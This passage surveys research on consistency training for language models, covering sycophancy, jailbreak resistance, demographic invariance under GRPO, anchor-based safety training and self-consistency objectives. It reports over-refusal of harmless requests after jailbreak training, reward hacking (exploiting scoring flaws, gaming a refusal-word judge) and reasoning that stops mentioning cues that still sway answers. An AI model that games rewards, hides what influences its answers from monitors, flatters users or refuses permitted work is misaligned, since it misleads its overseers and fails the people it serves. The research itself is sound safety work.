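| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
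| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 20 points, but the control also reduced it by seven, so over a third of the improvement may come from fine-tuning in general. The benefit carried over to most other cues, but not to position bias. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because position bias involves no biasing text for the model to ignore. Their method also couldn't train against position bias directly, because a judge has to see the two responses in some order.

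Although the model learned to resist several kinds of cue, training against sycophancy also did not make it more consistent across paraphrases. With ten wordings of each question, the entropy of its answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

### Matching hidden states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches hidden states instead of words. Let h be the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. Activation consistency training minimises the average of

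‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied hidden states from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the cue, the share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

Both methods reduced sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on outputs and 80.1% after training on hidden states. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and rose from 86.0% to 89.2% after training on outputs and 86.7% after training on hidden states. The source of the target answers affected accuracy on MMLU. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 89.1% after training on its own fresh answers.

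They also trained models against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will not refuse it. Here the clean prompt is the undisguised request. On one test set, training on outputs cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while training on hidden states cut it only to 52.2%. But training on outputs also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The model had become less sensitive both to the disguise and to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help.

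*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal quantities, including attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It also covers other problems, such as users who express frustration over several turns.

### When the clean answer is bad

Consistency training extends the model's behaviour on clean prompts to other prompts, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the jailbreak examples where the model had refused the undisguised request.

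In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have a fault, then applied consistency training. In models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, this behaviour fell by an average of 48.5 percentage points with training on outputs and 55.2 with training on hidden states. In models that had learned to be sycophantic, the same methods increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points respectively. Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean answers were often already sycophantic, so training reinforced the sycophancy.

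The danger is probably smaller for a finished chatbot. Averaged across the consistency methods tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

One of the planted faults was a shortcut like those in earlier sections, which linked the word "ambiance" to the rating of a restaurant review. Neither method reduced this fault reliably. Training on outputs reduced it in 14 of 20 runs, and training on hidden states did so in only six.

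### Matching rates instead of wording

A model trained to reproduce its clean response also learns not to mention the cue, since the clean response never does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a cue still changed the answer after training on outputs, the models' reasoning mentioned it less often than before. Checking the reasoning for bias would therefore reveal less of the bias that remains.

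Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. It matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Let T be 1 if a response picks the option the cue suggests and 0 if not, let p be the share of responses to the cued prompt that do so, and let p_ref be the share for the clean prompt. Each response to the cued prompt receives the reward

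−(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of its responses with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that does not follow it gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. When the two rates are equal, all the rewards are zero. The reward does not depend directly on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

On cues not used in training, rate matching reduced cue following as much as training on outputs did for Llama 3.1 8B, and more for GPT-OSS-20B. It mostly didn't change how often the models mentioned cues, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, but the model had to answer both versions of each question 128 times.

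The method does not need a clean prompt, because it can also pull several rates towards their average. For position bias, one could use it to make a judge prefer a given summary equally often in either order. Imran and colleagues did not try this, and used clean prompts throughout.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four consistency training methods on the same data. The methods matched outputs, hidden states, attention patterns or rates. They took questions that Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly without a cue, then suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of the questions. Every method made them follow suggestions far less often, by about the same amount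 for correct and wrong ones.

This is expected, because a model can minimise each of these objectives by ignoring the cue completely. Whether that is a fault depends on how informative the cue is. If a user's guess carries no information, a model should ignore it even when it happens to be right. But users often know things that a model does not, and then the model can reasonably treat their opinion as evidence and change its answer. Consistency training treats the user's opinion as irrelevant by design. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that took the cue's correctness into account, but these mostly weakened the whole effect.

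The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. Every cue in the training data came before the question. Among cues that the original Llama model followed at similar rates in both positions, matching hidden states removed 82% of harmful cue following when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. On Llama, rate matching was the method least affected by position. It also seemed robust on Gemma, but partly because the model had started answering "D" to 54% of questions, and a model that favours D follows few cues for other letters.

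Cues still influenced the models' answers through much the same internal route. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that carry this influence. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that cues caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

### Reward models and GRPO

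Consistency training needs a clean prompt on which the model behaves well. For race and gender, there may be no natural clean version, and good responses to different versions of a prompt may legitimately differ in names and pronouns. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead compare the quality of the responses to two versions of a prompt.

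They measure quality by r(x, y), the score that a reward model gives to a response y to a prompt x. Developers usually train such models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Scores for different prompts therefore need not share a scale.

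A common way to train on these scores is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets the value

(r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Three responses that score 2, 4 and 6 have values of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three that score 12, 14 and 16. If the first group answers a question from a woman and the second answers the same question from a man, the ten-point difference between the groups does not affect the values. GRPO cannot enforce invariance because it does not compare the two groups.

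GRPO can also create a difference if the reward model prefers different content for different people. Demir and colleagues used the reward model Skywork-V2 to score identical responses under both versions of a prompt. Scores averaged 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.24 points higher for a man than for a woman. GRPO removes this constant preference. But responses also scored higher under the prompt for which the model had written them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so it trains the model to tailor its responses to the group.

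### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four objectives on pairs of prompts, x and x′, that differ only in race or gender.

*Response matching* adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts to the GRPO loss. This penalises harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she", and small differences in the probabilities can still lead to very different texts. In one pair of prompts, the user asked about the role of a change-management executive, who was male in one prompt and female in the other. The average divergence was 0.007 per token, but the response about the woman made gender inclusion a main part of the job and said women were better listeners.

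*Reward symmetrisation* scores each response under both prompts and averages the results:

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

The function τ swaps the demographic words, so that "she can call tomorrow" becomes "he can call tomorrow". Averaging the scores from the two prompts penalises a response that scores well for only one group, but a response with scores of 10 and 2 still averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

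*Reward expectation matching* penalises the difference between average rewards. If μ is the average for responses to x and μ′ the average for responses to x′, the penalty is ½(μ − μ′)². But the two averages may be on different scales. If a reward model gives every response an extra point when the prompt mentions a man, the penalty will push two equally good sets of responses towards different levels of quality.

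*Transformed reward expectation matching* solves this by comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt. It minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where y is a response to x, y′ is a response to x′, and E is the average over the model's responses. Suppose x concerns a woman. The first term takes the responses written for her and those written for the man, rewrites the latter to refer to a woman, and scores both sets under her prompt. An extra point for one prompt now raises both averages equally and cancels out. The second term does the same under the man's prompt.

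Meeting this objective, like passing the independence tests of Veitch and colleagues, is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. If a model's answers recommended saving to women and investing to men, and the reward model scored both kinds of advice equally, the penalty would be zero.

The function τ follows fixed rules and does not change names or subtler demographic cues. A language model could change these, but running it on every response would take a lot of compute and might introduce other differences.

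### Invariant, dependent and agnostic prompts

Demir and colleagues assembled 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public datasets and labelled each pair by whether the demographic attribute should affect the answer. In the 1,737 *invariant* pairs, both people should get the same substance and tone, as with cooking instructions. In the 379 *dependent* pairs, a correct answer requires the attribute, as with a request for notable female filmmakers. In the 466 *agnostic* pairs, either approach is reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

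GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy written with domain experts. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels involve contestable value judgements.

### Ordinary training increased the differences

The starting model was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, and it was then trained for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO made the responses more helpful according to the reward model, but it also increased demographic differences. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on difference-awareness questions where equal treatment is right.

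Three language models also judged free-text responses on whether the advice would change with the person's group, whether the response assumed a different level of ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it commented on demographics without being asked. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four.

The new objectives gained about as much reward on prompts that did not involve a person. They slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. For example, reward expectation matching ended with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model had. Transformed matching scored best on free text, and most of its remaining failures were unnecessary comments or disclaimers rather than different advice.

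Multiple-choice tests were misleading. On BBQ, the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model, even though its free-text responses were worse on every criterion. Response matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much less well in free text. A penalty on next-token probabilities can stabilise a single-letter answer without stabilising an answer several paragraphs long.

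The free-text scores could miss differences that only a direct comparison would reveal, because each judge saw only one response and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. The judges gave identical scores on 81% of ratings for invariant prompts, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair.

The size of the increase may also be unusual. The starting model had been trained to avoid demographic content and was then trained only on prompts that mentioned race or gender. Most developers would use a wider mixture of prompts.

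A second experiment mixed invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts, and applied the penalties only to the invariant ones. Symmetrisation and transformed matching again improved free-text responses to invariant prompts, and responses to dependent prompts stayed close in quality to the starting model's. But the DiscrimEval gap was as large as under ordinary GRPO. On difference-awareness questions that required a distinction, the model trained with transformed matching also gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The model had therefore not fully learned when to be invariant, even though the training pairs were correctly labelled.

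### Making the reward model invariant

If a language model learns a bias from its reward model, one option is to correct the reward model first. Demir and colleagues describe two attempts. In 2025, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model with a penalty on statistical dependence between its hidden states and an attribute that should not affect its scores, much as Veitch and colleagues did with classifiers' predictions. In 2026, Choi and colleagues imposed fairness constraints, including counterfactual fairness, on reward models. They also derived a limit on how much less fair a language model could become when trained on the resulting scores.

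An invariant reward model would remove the incentive to tailor responses, and developers could use it to train many language models. But it needs the same distinction between relevant and irrelevant attributes. A reward model that ignored gender everywhere could not score a list of female filmmakers on whether it contained only women. Making it ignore one attribute also leaves its other biases in place, such as those towards length and flattery that Fein and colleagues found.

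### A fixed reference for safety training

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs of prompts where one version is easier to score than the other, whereas the two versions of a demographic prompt are equally hard to score. A program can check a multiple-choice answer about whether to comply with a harmful request, but a free-text response to a disguised version of the request needs a judge model, which can make mistakes or reward superficial features.

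One could penalise the variance of the risks across these versions, as V-REx does. Suppose the risk is 0.2 on the multiple-choice version and 0.8 on the free-text version. The penalised loss is

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + λ(R₁ − R₂)²/4

If λ is above about 1.7, raising R₁ from 0.2 lowers this loss, so training can close the gap partly by making the model worse at the multiple-choice version, where it was reliable.

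Anchor Invariance Regularization prevents this by treating the easily checked version as a fixed reference, or anchor. Its penalty is

Σ_c (R_c − R_anchor)²

where the sum runs over the other versions. When computing the gradient, the method treats R_anchor as a constant, so the penalty can close the gap only by changing the risk on the other versions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, however, so performance on the anchor can still change as a side effect.

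The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the share of tasks on which the model got every version right, a measure as strict as the consistency rates described earlier. The new prompts came from different models and procedures than the familiar ones.

| Training | Safety, familiar | Moral, familiar | Maths, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, new | Maths, new |
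|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 34.3% | 64.6% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4% | 7.2% | 60.7% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with anchor | 84.6% | 59.9% | 63.7% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

Compared with plain GRPO, the anchor raised the average score across the three subjects by 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 points on new ones. V-REx did great damage in safety and moral reasoning but little in mathematics, where most versions are easy to check. This supports the explanation that a symmetric penalty does harm when one version's score is less reliable. With GSPO, a related training algorithm, the anchor raised the average on new prompts from 30.2% to 54.8%, although the score for new mathematics problems fell slightly.

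In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the free-text judge with a crude rule that gave full reward to any response containing typical refusal words. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. The model trained with the anchor also earned high rewards from the rule, but a stricter judge rated it better.

The method compares a program's score for one version with a judge model's score for another, which raises the problem of scale that Demir and colleagues identified. The penalty also works in both directions. If free-text responses score higher than the anchor, the method treats the excess as exploitation and lowers their scores, even though the model might be better at that version.

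The anchor also brought the hidden states for different versions of a task closer together, and their average distance from the group's centre fell from 86.5 to 71.5. This is desirable only if the hidden states for tasks with different answers stay apart, since otherwise it could create more counterexample pairs.

### Self-consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency in general instead of treating each failure separately. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, and each of two contradictory responses can look fine when read alone. They propose maximising

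E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where φ scores two prompts and their responses together. In the simplest case, φ is −1 if the prompts have a certain relation but the responses lack the matching one, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, the prompts would ask the same question with different user opinions, and the responses should mean the same.

This framework also covers equivariance, which requires the answer to change in a particular way when the input does. Unlike invariance training, it could therefore penalise a model that keeps its old diagnosis after the decisive symptoms have changed.

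Writing φ correctly can be difficult. Pres and colleagues give a rule for factual consistency under which contradictory statements should receive contradictory verdicts. This rule would penalise a model for correctly rejecting both "Berlin is in France" and "Berlin is in Spain", which contradict each other but are both false. Pres and colleagues argue that checking a relation between responses is still usually easier than writing the right response, and that language models can do much of the checking.

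They also accept that a model could satisfy φ by giving vague answers that never contradict each other, so they recommend combining φ with ordinary training for helpfulness. They do not want models to be perfectly consistent. How much flexibility a model would lose is an open question.

The proposal extends to what a model says about itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's description of its behaviour match what it does. In one example, a model states a rule that implies it would refuse a request, but then complies with the request. Training can remove the inconsistency by making the model refuse or by relaxing the stated rule to permit the response.
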